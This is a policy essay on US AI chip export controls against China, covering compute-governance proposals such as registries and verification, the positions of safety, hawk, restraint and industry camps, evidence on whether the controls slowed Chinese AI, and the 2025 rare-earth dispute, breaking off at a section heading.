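# AI chip controls: the safety case for keeping them and the restraint case for loosening them

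## The chips, the controls and the two camps

AI chip controls are government rules about who may buy the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. A firm needs a US government licence to sell China the most capable AI chips or the machines for making them. The government's stated reasons included weapons development and human rights abuses. Others have since come to support the rules because they fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help terrorists build weapons. They see chips as the one ingredient of AI that a government can count, withhold and inspect.

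Restraint is a school of American foreign policy that prefers coexistence with rival powers to dominance over them. Its advocates also dislike the idea of an AI race, but many think the controls on China help cause it and want those controls loosened. The safety and restraint camps therefore both want a slower race but give opposite advice about the best-known policy for slowing it. They disagree on substance, but also partly because the word "controls" covers several quite different policies.

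### What the chips do and why so few firms make them

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on a batch of data, measure its error, and adjust the weights to reduce that error. They repeat this up to millions of times over weeks or months. Researchers measure the work by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the total at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4, ten thousand times as many.

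No single chip could do that in a useful time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a top speed of 990 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and assumes that a training run gets about 30% of that. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have taken one H100 some 2,100 years, or 20,000 of them about five and a half weeks. The chips also need very fast links, because each holds only a piece of the model and has to keep exchanging results with the rest.

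Once a model is trained, running it to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs many thousands. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work. A shortage of chips therefore makes it harder for a country both to build models and to use them.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At that point, five American companies (Amazon,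 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months.

The main designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Manufacturing is much harder to enter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the parts of the leading American designs to a handful of suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic wafers that do the computing, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique that conventional packaging cannot match. The main bottleneck shifted from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

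TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine costs $250 million, according to Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026). The technology took more than two decades to develop, and ASML spent over €6 billion on the research, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Older machines can be used for some purposes, but they are significantly less efficient. To become self-sufficient in chips, China is trying to reproduce this whole supply chain at home, and the American controls are effective because that is difficult.

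### Why governments can get a grip on chips

Two papers contributed most to the theory of compute governance (steering AI through computing power). In one, Sastry and colleagues make the general case, starting from four properties of AI chips.

Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one decides who may use it, and a chip in use by one user is unavailable to another. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, by contrast, and the US government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. Their supply chain is also concentrated. Belfield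 notes that goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three.

AI chips are also a tiny share of all chips: Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A government can regulate them without regulating phones, laptops and games consoles, which matters a lot to anyone worried about surveillance.

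Sastry and colleagues say control over chips could give a government three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. *Visibility* means knowing who is building what. An international registry could record each chip's owner from the factory onward, and cloud companies could report their largest customers. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Allocation* means deciding who gets computing power, whether by subsidising universities and poorer countries or by refusing sales to a rival. *Enforcement* means making sure rules are followed, possibly through the hardware itself. A chip might carry a digital licence that a regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. Another idea is a switch that lets the riskiest training runs start only if several parties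 consent, modelled on the locks that stop any one person from arming a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues call these hardware mechanisms highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which of the options, if any, are desirable.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the other founding paper, proposes a way for states that do not trust each other to verify each other's training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights it is working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run that produced them (the data, settings and intermediate results). Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the declared run really would have produced the snapshot, using a method that keeps the model secret. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a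 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The remaining loophole is a secret stock of chips that no inspector knows to sample, so Shavit also wants governments to monitor the supply chain and account for every chip.

Besides open technical problems, Shavit lists a practical one: hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs and some in places no government could identify. Every further year of sales without those features adds to the number of chips the scheme cannot cover.

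Chip controls may become less effective because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given level of ability each year. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models keep needing more, so the number of companies at the frontier should stay small. That seems right, but as the computing power needed for a dangerous ability falls, chip policy can delay its spread but probably not prevent it. Small specialised models are a separate gap in the controls, since some need relatively little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ FLOP.

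Distributed training is the more direct threat to detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on machines spread across continents. A developer could also split one run between several cloud companies so that each part falls below the reporting threshold. The paper warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on spotting big buildings. It is a weaker objection to counting chips as they leave the factory, because a scattered training run still needs the chips.

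*Beyond Training* (2026) raises a different problem. Developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. Thresholds based only on training FLOP don't count this extra computation, which makes them less effective. But the computation still needs chips, so this trend, if anything, gives more power to whoever controls them.

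### Denying, tracking and limiting

People who argue about chip controls often have different policies in mind.

Denying chips means refusing to sell them to a particular rival. American export rules do this to China and some other countries, but leave American developers free to buy as many chips as they can pay for. If those developers are ahead, denial doesn't directly slow the most advanced AI. It could still have an indirect effect, for instance if a comfortable lead makes the leader more willing to pause.

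Tracking means knowing where chips are and perhaps what they are doing, whoever owns them. A registry and Shavit's inspections are both forms of tracking. Tracking takes no computing power away from anyone who follows the rules.

Limiting means capping everyone's use, including the leader's. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on chip production, which would be simple but would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories. They also sketch a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most new chips at market price and release them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. For example, the reserve might review orders every six months, fill half of each outstanding order and hold back the rest. Sastry and colleagues note that societies rarely give policymakers the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

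Limiting depends on tracking, since no state will hold back its own developers without some way of checking on the others. Denial also needs some tracking, to catch smugglers, but it can undermine both tracking and limiting because it gives the target a reason to hide chips and build its own. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting China's access could in time produce a wholly separate supply chain, reducing interdependence and the ability to govern AI through chips. A registry of chips leaving TSMC's factories would not cover chips made in Chinese ones. Others reply, as the same paper records, that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. Part of the disagreement between the two camps is over how much the controls added to that effort.

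Verification could also replace denying access to chips. Shavit suggested that if the United States and China could agree on acceptable uses for restricted chips, and could check that Chinese companies kept to them, they might prevent or reverse future restrictions. On this view, governments deny access because they cannot tell harmless training runs from dangerous ones.

### Who wants what

At least four groups take part in the debate, and their slogans overlap more than their aims do.

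Safety advocates think advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. They most need tracking, and many also want limits, but they disagree about denial. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity for the magazine Asterisk in 2023, called export controls "one rather blunt tool" for keeping chips in countries that enforce safety rules. Ideally, the employee wrote, governments could avoid export controls by regulating only the largest and riskiest projects, so lightly that other countries might adopt the rules voluntarily. Other safety advocates support denial more strongly because they expect a country with a large compute lead to have more room for caution.

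Hawks want the United States to stay ahead. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026), a Brookings Institution podcast, played clips of two members of President Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the American lead, "We want to make sure that we keep that lead", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". For hawks, the purpose of the controls is to deny China chips, and tracking the chips is a way to enforce that. Limits on American developers would defeat the goal of staying ahead. Hawks and safety advocates can therefore support the same export rule for years, then disagree when someone proposes slowing down American laboratories.

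Restraint is a strategy that would limit American military commitments abroad to a few interests that matter for American safety. People outside foreign policy often mistake it for pacifism or sympathy with Beijing. Eugene Gholz, Daryl Press and Harvey Sapolsky gave the strategy its name in a 1997 article, "Come Home, America", which argued that the United States was secure enough after the Cold War to give up most of its military commitments abroad. The fullest statement is *Restraint*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Barry Posen. It argues against what Posen calls liberal hegemony, the policy of keeping the United States far stronger than any other country and using that strength to shape the world. Posen considers this policy costly and self-defeating, because rivals build up their forces in response, while allies spend too little on their own defence or take risks in the expectation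 that the United States will rescue them.

Someone who accepts this would understandably distrust *technological* primacy too. A lasting American lead in AI would have military uses, and Chinese planners cannot know what a future president would do with it. They may see a step that Washington regards as defensive as preparation for coercion, a problem known as the security dilemma. Keeping the lead also has no natural stopping point, since it must be renewed with each generation of chips. But applying Posen's argument to the chip rules is an inference. His book appeared eight years before them, and it counts the balance of power in Europe and Asia among the interests worth defending. A restrainer who feared Chinese dominance of Asia could defend some export controls as a cheaper alternative to aircraft carriers. Restraint more clearly rules out denying China chips for the sake of permanent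 superiority. It is compatible in principle with tracking or limits that both sides accept.

Sellers want exports for commercial reasons. Chipmakers were among the sharpest critics of the first controls and stressed how much they depended on China. Those who argue for American market share add that a customer who cannot buy American chips will buy someone else's. They reach the same conclusion about exports as the restrainers, so the two groups can sound alike in a debate about a particular licence. But a company that depends on selling AI chips has little reason to welcome a cap on how many the world may use, and it may be happy for the race to go faster.

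Many people belong in more than one group. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor AI safety, and an agreement under which only countries with certified safety rules could import advanced chips, so that countries are rewarded with access for joining and denied chips for unsafe conduct. He also proposes that the United States and its allies run the largest training projects together, which would suit many hawks, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's final phase. Sastry and colleagues report that the defence analyst Paul Scharre thought the 2022 controls came too early and that it would have been wiser to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. His reasoning is strategic, but the advice would also have suited chip sellers.

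Doubting the "race" doesn't make someone a restrainer either. Both of Hass's guests, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, rejected the word as too simple. Edelman said that in the United States it served mostly to rationalise policy after the fact. But Chan still thought the export controls were limiting Chinese laboratories' computing power and slowing them down, and Edelman wanted the United States to stay at the frontier.

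Because the aims of chip policy are so mixed, three narrower questions about each episode since October 2022 are more useful than asking whether it "worked". Did it slow AI, and if so, did it slow the frontier or only China? Did it help or hurt verification, by changing how many of the world's chips inspectors could one day find and how willing governments are to let them in? Did it raise the risk of conflict between the United States and China? A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a rule that holds Chinese laboratories back by a year may also persuade Beijing never to let foreign inspectors near its chips.

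## The October 2022 controls and whether they slowed Chinese AI

The argument began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, announced controls to deny China advanced AI chips. It has revised them several times since, largely because companies kept finding legal ways to sell China chips nearly as good as the restricted ones. Four years after the announcement, China has much less AI computing power than the United States, and its best models trail the American ones by some months. It is less clear how much of that delay the controls caused, or whether it will last.

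### How the rules work

For finished chips, the bureau originally set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it crossed both. The first was a speed score of 4,800. The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second threshold was for how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips. An exporter can still apply to sell China a chip above the thresholds, but the bureau will usually refuse.

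The limits on chipmaking depend on what a factory produces, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Applications to sell American equipment to a Chinese-owned factory face a "presumption of denial" if it makes processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors). Multinational companies with factories in China get a case-by-case review. Americans also need a licence to help such factories develop or produce advanced chips.

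The rules also apply to foreign companies. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can count as a controlled export if the factory used American technology to make it. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar restrictions.

The most important limit on chipmaking machines predates the October 2022 controls. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reportedly ordered one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in April 2018, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC has had to use older machines, which can print very fine patterns only by going over the same layer several times. This spoils more chips and makes each working chip more expensive.

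Nvidia soon got around the chip thresholds by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more. It also covered data-centre chips scoring as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, because buyers could otherwise make up for slower modern chips by using more of them.

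The 2023 revision also extended the rules to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. In Saudi Arabia, for example, the bureau would probably refuse an H100 to a subsidiary of China's Alibaba but approve one for a subsidiary of France's OVHcloud, according to CSET.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with less raw speed but plenty of fast memory, which suits inference. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, tightened the limits on chipmaking tools and added 140 companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the Trump administration required a licence for it, a decision it reversed within months.

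None of these revisions stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying, such as the H100, in data centres abroad. The Biden administration tried to limit this in its final days with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

### What the government wanted

The bureau's press release linked advanced chips to Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the first big revision, adds that China wants advanced AI models to help it surpass the American military. The government's reasoning therefore included the risk that China might use the most capable AI models in a war, but not the risk that such models might be dangerous in American hands or escape anyone's control.

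Officials also wanted a lead for its own sake. Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal is close to the technological primacy that restrainers distrust.

The controls did not aim for a verified slowdown for everyone. They put no limit on American developers, and the bureau said in the 2023 text that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership, which Congress had said in 2018 was required for national security. The bureau also did not offer to relax the rules if China limited its own AI development.

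The package did include one kind of inspection, the "end-use check", in which American officials confirm that a foreign buyer is who it says it is and is using the goods as promised. Under a policy issued the same day, if a foreign government stalls a check for 60 days, the buyer goes on a warning list, and after another 60 days it can move to the Entity List. These checks help enforce the controls, but an inspector would not learn from them what model somebody was training, and they apply only to buyers of American goods.

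### How far behind China's chips are

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's flagship chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. With fewer and slower chips, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because it can't get the machines that would let it pack transistors more densely.

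David Feith (2026) gave a lower estimate in *AI and the American Dream*, telling a Senate committee that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. He cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Feith handled technology policy on President Trump's National Security Council and wants tighter controls, but his figure is compatible with Somala and Bye's because it compares Huawei with all American producers, while theirs compares it with Nvidia alone.

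Satellite images also show the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat, and so how many chips, the buildings could handle. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

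Production figures overstate China's disadvantage, though, because most of the chips it uses did not come from SMIC's factories. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips legally for years and have smuggled in many more. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that China had smuggled in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That implies a Chinese total of about two million. Five American companies owned about 14 million at the time, if one applies Epoch AI's estimate of their share to the number of chips ever sold. They therefore had about seven times as many installed chips as China, and counting other American owners would make the gap larger.

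The controls did not cause all of this. Kyle Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese laboratories also have much less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of that difference would exist without export controls, but most AI spending goes to chips and the buildings that hold them, so a company that can't buy the chips will also spend less.

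Chinese executives mostly say that limited access to chips is holding back their AI work. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing power the most severe problem in May 2025. These statements are fairly credible because they are awkward to make to customers and investors.

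*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites media reports suggesting that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be sitting unused. Many are in data centres that state-owned companies built and run badly. The controls may have made this worse by leading officials to think AI chips were worth hoarding. If the reports are right, the best Chinese laboratories are short of chips while many others in the country sit idle, and better management could partly offset the controls.

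### From a chip gap to a delay

Converting a ratio of chips into the number of months a country is behind also requires knowing how fast computing power is growing.

Suppose one country's largest training run uses ten times as much computing power as another's, and both grow fourfold a year. The trailing country's largest run will use four times as much as it does now after one year and sixteen times as much after two, so it will reach the leader's present level in about 20 months. In general, the lag in years is the logarithm of the gap (here, ten) divided by the logarithm of annual growth (here, four).

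Better algorithms shorten the delay. If they triple the usefulness of each unit of computing power every year, and both countries have them, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and the same tenfold gap amounts to a delay of only about 11 months.

| Gap in computing power | Delay from computing power alone | Delay if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
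| 7 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25 times | 28 months | 16 months |

Large gaps in chips therefore produce fairly small gaps in time. Even if Chinese developers had to rely entirely on Huawei, at a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, they would be only about 16 months behind on these assumptions. The delay also depends on how fast everyone else advances. If effective computing power only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would put the leader more than three years ahead, so a general slowdown would make an existing lead last much longer.

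The calculation is crude because it assumes that a country puts a fixed share of its chips into its largest training run, which is far from true. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. A government that pushed its companies to pool their chips could offset much of its disadvantage in chips. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project expected a five-to-one American lead in chips to keep China only three to six months behind.

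In the spring of 2025, the gap between Chinese and American models looked close to zero. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more chips. AI Frontiers judged in July that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models, but added that the gap might widen once American companies had built much larger clusters. By April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said they could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed both the export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

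These are different people's judgements on different measures, so the apparent trend is weak evidence. Still, it roughly fits the idea that chip limits take a few years to affect models. Existing stocks take time to use up, and the first controls left good chips on sale for another year.

Chips affect how many copies of a model can run, as well as how good the model is. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for outside developers, presumably because it could not run enough copies to meet demand. A country can have a model nearly as good as the best and still have too few chips to serve everyone who wants it, or to run the many copies that automated research would need.

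### Two readings of DeepSeek

People who argue that the controls failed most often cite DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The company released a model that competed with the best American ones and said training it had been cheap, and on 27 January the NASDAQ fell by over 3%. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to be resourceful. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models.

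But DeepSeek had trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 thresholds. So the episode is better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of what happens when China can't get good chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes roughly this view, treating DeepSeek's technical advances as real and attributing its success partly to how the government first implemented the controls.

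Even the H800 seems to have been a handicap. Liang said the restrictions meant Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. With effective computing power growing twelvefold a year, that is a delay of three to seven months. Liang's figure is rough, and he is an interested party, but it suggests that the first, leaky version of the rules had some effect.

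DeepSeek refutes one strong claim for the controls, that a shortage of the best chips would keep Chinese laboratories well away from the frontier. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because an American laboratory can adopt DeepSeek's published methods and run them on many more chips.

### The case that the controls are futile

Critics say that restricted chips still reach China, that the controls push Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips, and that they speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls pointless. For restrainers, if the controls barely delay Chinese AI, the United States is antagonising China for nothing.

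Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that promotes restraint, wrote that every attempt to exclude China, however carefully tailored, "inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes". The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) quotes him approvingly and compares the contest between Nvidia's designers and the bureau to whack-a-mole.

Events have supported Werner's view. Besides the smuggled Nvidia chips, a shell company obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC before anyone stopped it in 2024. That made TSMC a bigger supplier to Huawei than any factory in China. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also seems to have let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Feith says this went on for months, until the bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026.

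Smuggling on that scale is embarrassing, but it doesn't make the policy futile. If a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, the American advantage without them would have been about ten to one instead of seven to one. By the same calculation as before, smuggling saved China about two months. That figure would be larger if the smuggled chips went mostly to the best laboratories, which seems plausible.

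The argument from efficiency is weaker. Chinese laboratories have worked hard on efficiency, but most of the techniques are available to American companies too, and they multiply what a company can do with the chips it already has. Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory. The exception is distillation, which Chan also describes, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Distillation helps only developers that are behind, and it can't take them past the model they are copying.

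The hardest question is whether the controls have sped up China's effort to make its own chips. The Stimson Center argues that they have. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014 with unimpressive results, partly because of corruption and partly because Chinese technology companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. The controls took that choice away, so domestic suppliers suddenly had buyers who urgently needed them to succeed. Chan agrees that American policy greatly sped up the effort. He reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

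Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted independence from foreign chips anyway. In 2009 its government was publishing papers on the risks of relying on them, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every part of the industry by 2030. Gregory Allen (2025) adds in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that in 2019 the memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain, when no significant controls applied to it. China also came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without American export controls to spur it on.

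Allen's examples are good evidence that China would have pursued self-sufficiency regardless of the controls, but weaker evidence that the controls made no difference to its speed. YMTC's managers were acting on fear of future controls, after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. Allen himself says that the ZTE case made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders and that controls increased China's desire for its own suppliers, but he argues that this desire doesn't give China the ability to build the industry.

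Much of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines as the same policy. Refusing to sell China chips probably does help its chip industry, because Huawei gets customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. Controls on machines limit how many chips Huawei can supply to those customers, and how good they are. SMIC has been stuck at the 7-nanometre generation for years, and AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had had extreme ultraviolet machines. Free trade in chipmaking machines had been helping China catch up. American suppliers sold it $1.4 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2014 and $6.8 billion in 2021, often with training and advice.

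The rise in Chinese companies' market share is also less impressive than it looks. Their share would have risen even if they had made no more chips than before, because Nvidia was selling fewer. Their output has grown too, but from a low base and with a lot of help from TSMC.

The controls leak badly, and China's drive for self-sufficiency predates them. Still, the limits on chipmaking machines have held back China's chipmakers, and Chinese laboratories would have more computing power without the limits on chips. It remains unclear whether China will make competitive chips sooner or later than if the United States had kept selling it chips. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI now and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. That seems most likely, although if Somala and Bye are right, any speed-up would come after 2030.

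### What this did to AI as a whole

Slowing Chinese AI differs from slowing AI overall, because American companies were ahead throughout this period. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

The controls may even have sent more chips to American customers. When ASML can't sell an advanced machine to China, it sells it to someone else. Its finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever they are made. Allen concludes that the controls mostly moved advanced production out of China without reducing the total. The same is probably true of the chips. Memory and packaging limit how many anyone can make, and Nvidia can use whatever it doesn't use for Chinese customers to supply American ones.

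On the other hand, the controls may have eased the race between the United States and China. Allen thinks that without them China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. Two countries with clusters of that size might have raced each other harder than one country races a distant follower. But nobody can test this, and American laboratories have been racing hard against each other anyway. The remaining hope is that the leader will use its lead to be more careful, but the rules don't require that.

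The controls' effects on verification are mixed and so far fairly small. A registry at TSMC would miss SMIC's output, which is likely to grow each year. China has also learned to expect the United States to use its place in the supply chain as a weapon, and in 2025 China used its own control of rare earths the same way. But Huawei's chips are still few compared with Nvidia's, and the largest clusters of them are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye found the Horinger campus from public documents and commercial satellite images, without any help from China. However, their estimate of its computing power ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would still have to go in and count the chips to know whether China was keeping to a limit.

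## China's rare-earth retaliation in 2025 and the escalation argument

Restrainers expect chip controls to provoke China, and their best evidence comes from 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths. These 17 metals are used in powerful magnets, missiles and chipmaking, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The dispute escalated in the spring and again in the autumn, and both times Washington and Beijing backed down. Tariffs started it, but American rules on chips and other technology helped prolong it.

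### April to June

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, with China among the main targets. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers metals, alloys, oxides and magnets, including magnets made with dysprosium and terbium, two elements that help magnets keep their strength when hot. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention tariffs, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was responding to them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also treats the licences as a reaction to the tariffs. The US restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip came later that month, so it cannot have been the cause.

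Negotiators in Geneva agreed on 12 May to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The next day the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. Earlier controls had limited what China could buy, but this warning concerned chips that a Chinese company had designed.

In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS named three Huawei Ascend chips that it presumed to be illegal. It reasoned that Huawei probably used American software to design the chips, or its factory used machines based on American technology. Huawei would then have needed an American licence to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. Without those licences the chips are illegal, and anyone who knowingly buys, uses or finances them also breaks the law and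 could face fines and prison. BIS had first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would be a violation. It later deleted that phrase but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

MOFCOM responded on 21 May with its own legal threat. Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, quotes a spokesperson who said that anyone helping to enforce the American restrictions risked violating Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that officials can order a company that does this to stop, and that Chinese companies can sue it for compensation. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, could therefore face legal trouble with Washington for using Ascend chips and with Beijing for refusing to use them.

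CSIS also reports that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the Ascend guidance. If the guidance was the reason, this is the clearest case in 2025 of a chip rule leading to rare-earth retaliation, but Chinese officials don't seem to have linked the two in public. When a reporter asked on 29 May what would persuade China to cancel or suspend the April licences, the ministry's spokesperson replied only that such controls were common international practice (MOFCOM, 2025). At the same press conference, the spokesperson urged Washington to drop its chip restrictions and uphold the Geneva agreement.

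The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, and by suspending licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. It also announced plans to revoke Chinese students' visas. China protested on 2 June (Bodeen, 2025, *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'*). The next day its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the chip controls, the software ban and the visa plan had seriously disrupted the Geneva agreement. Ethane is a raw material for plastics and has no obvious connection to national security. By this point both governments were using export controls simply to gain leverage.

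In a June 2025 deal, China promised to license rare-earth exports, and the United States promised to lift its new restrictions and allow licensed sales of the H20. CSIS thinks Washington also committed, at least implicitly, to holding off on new export controls.

### September to November

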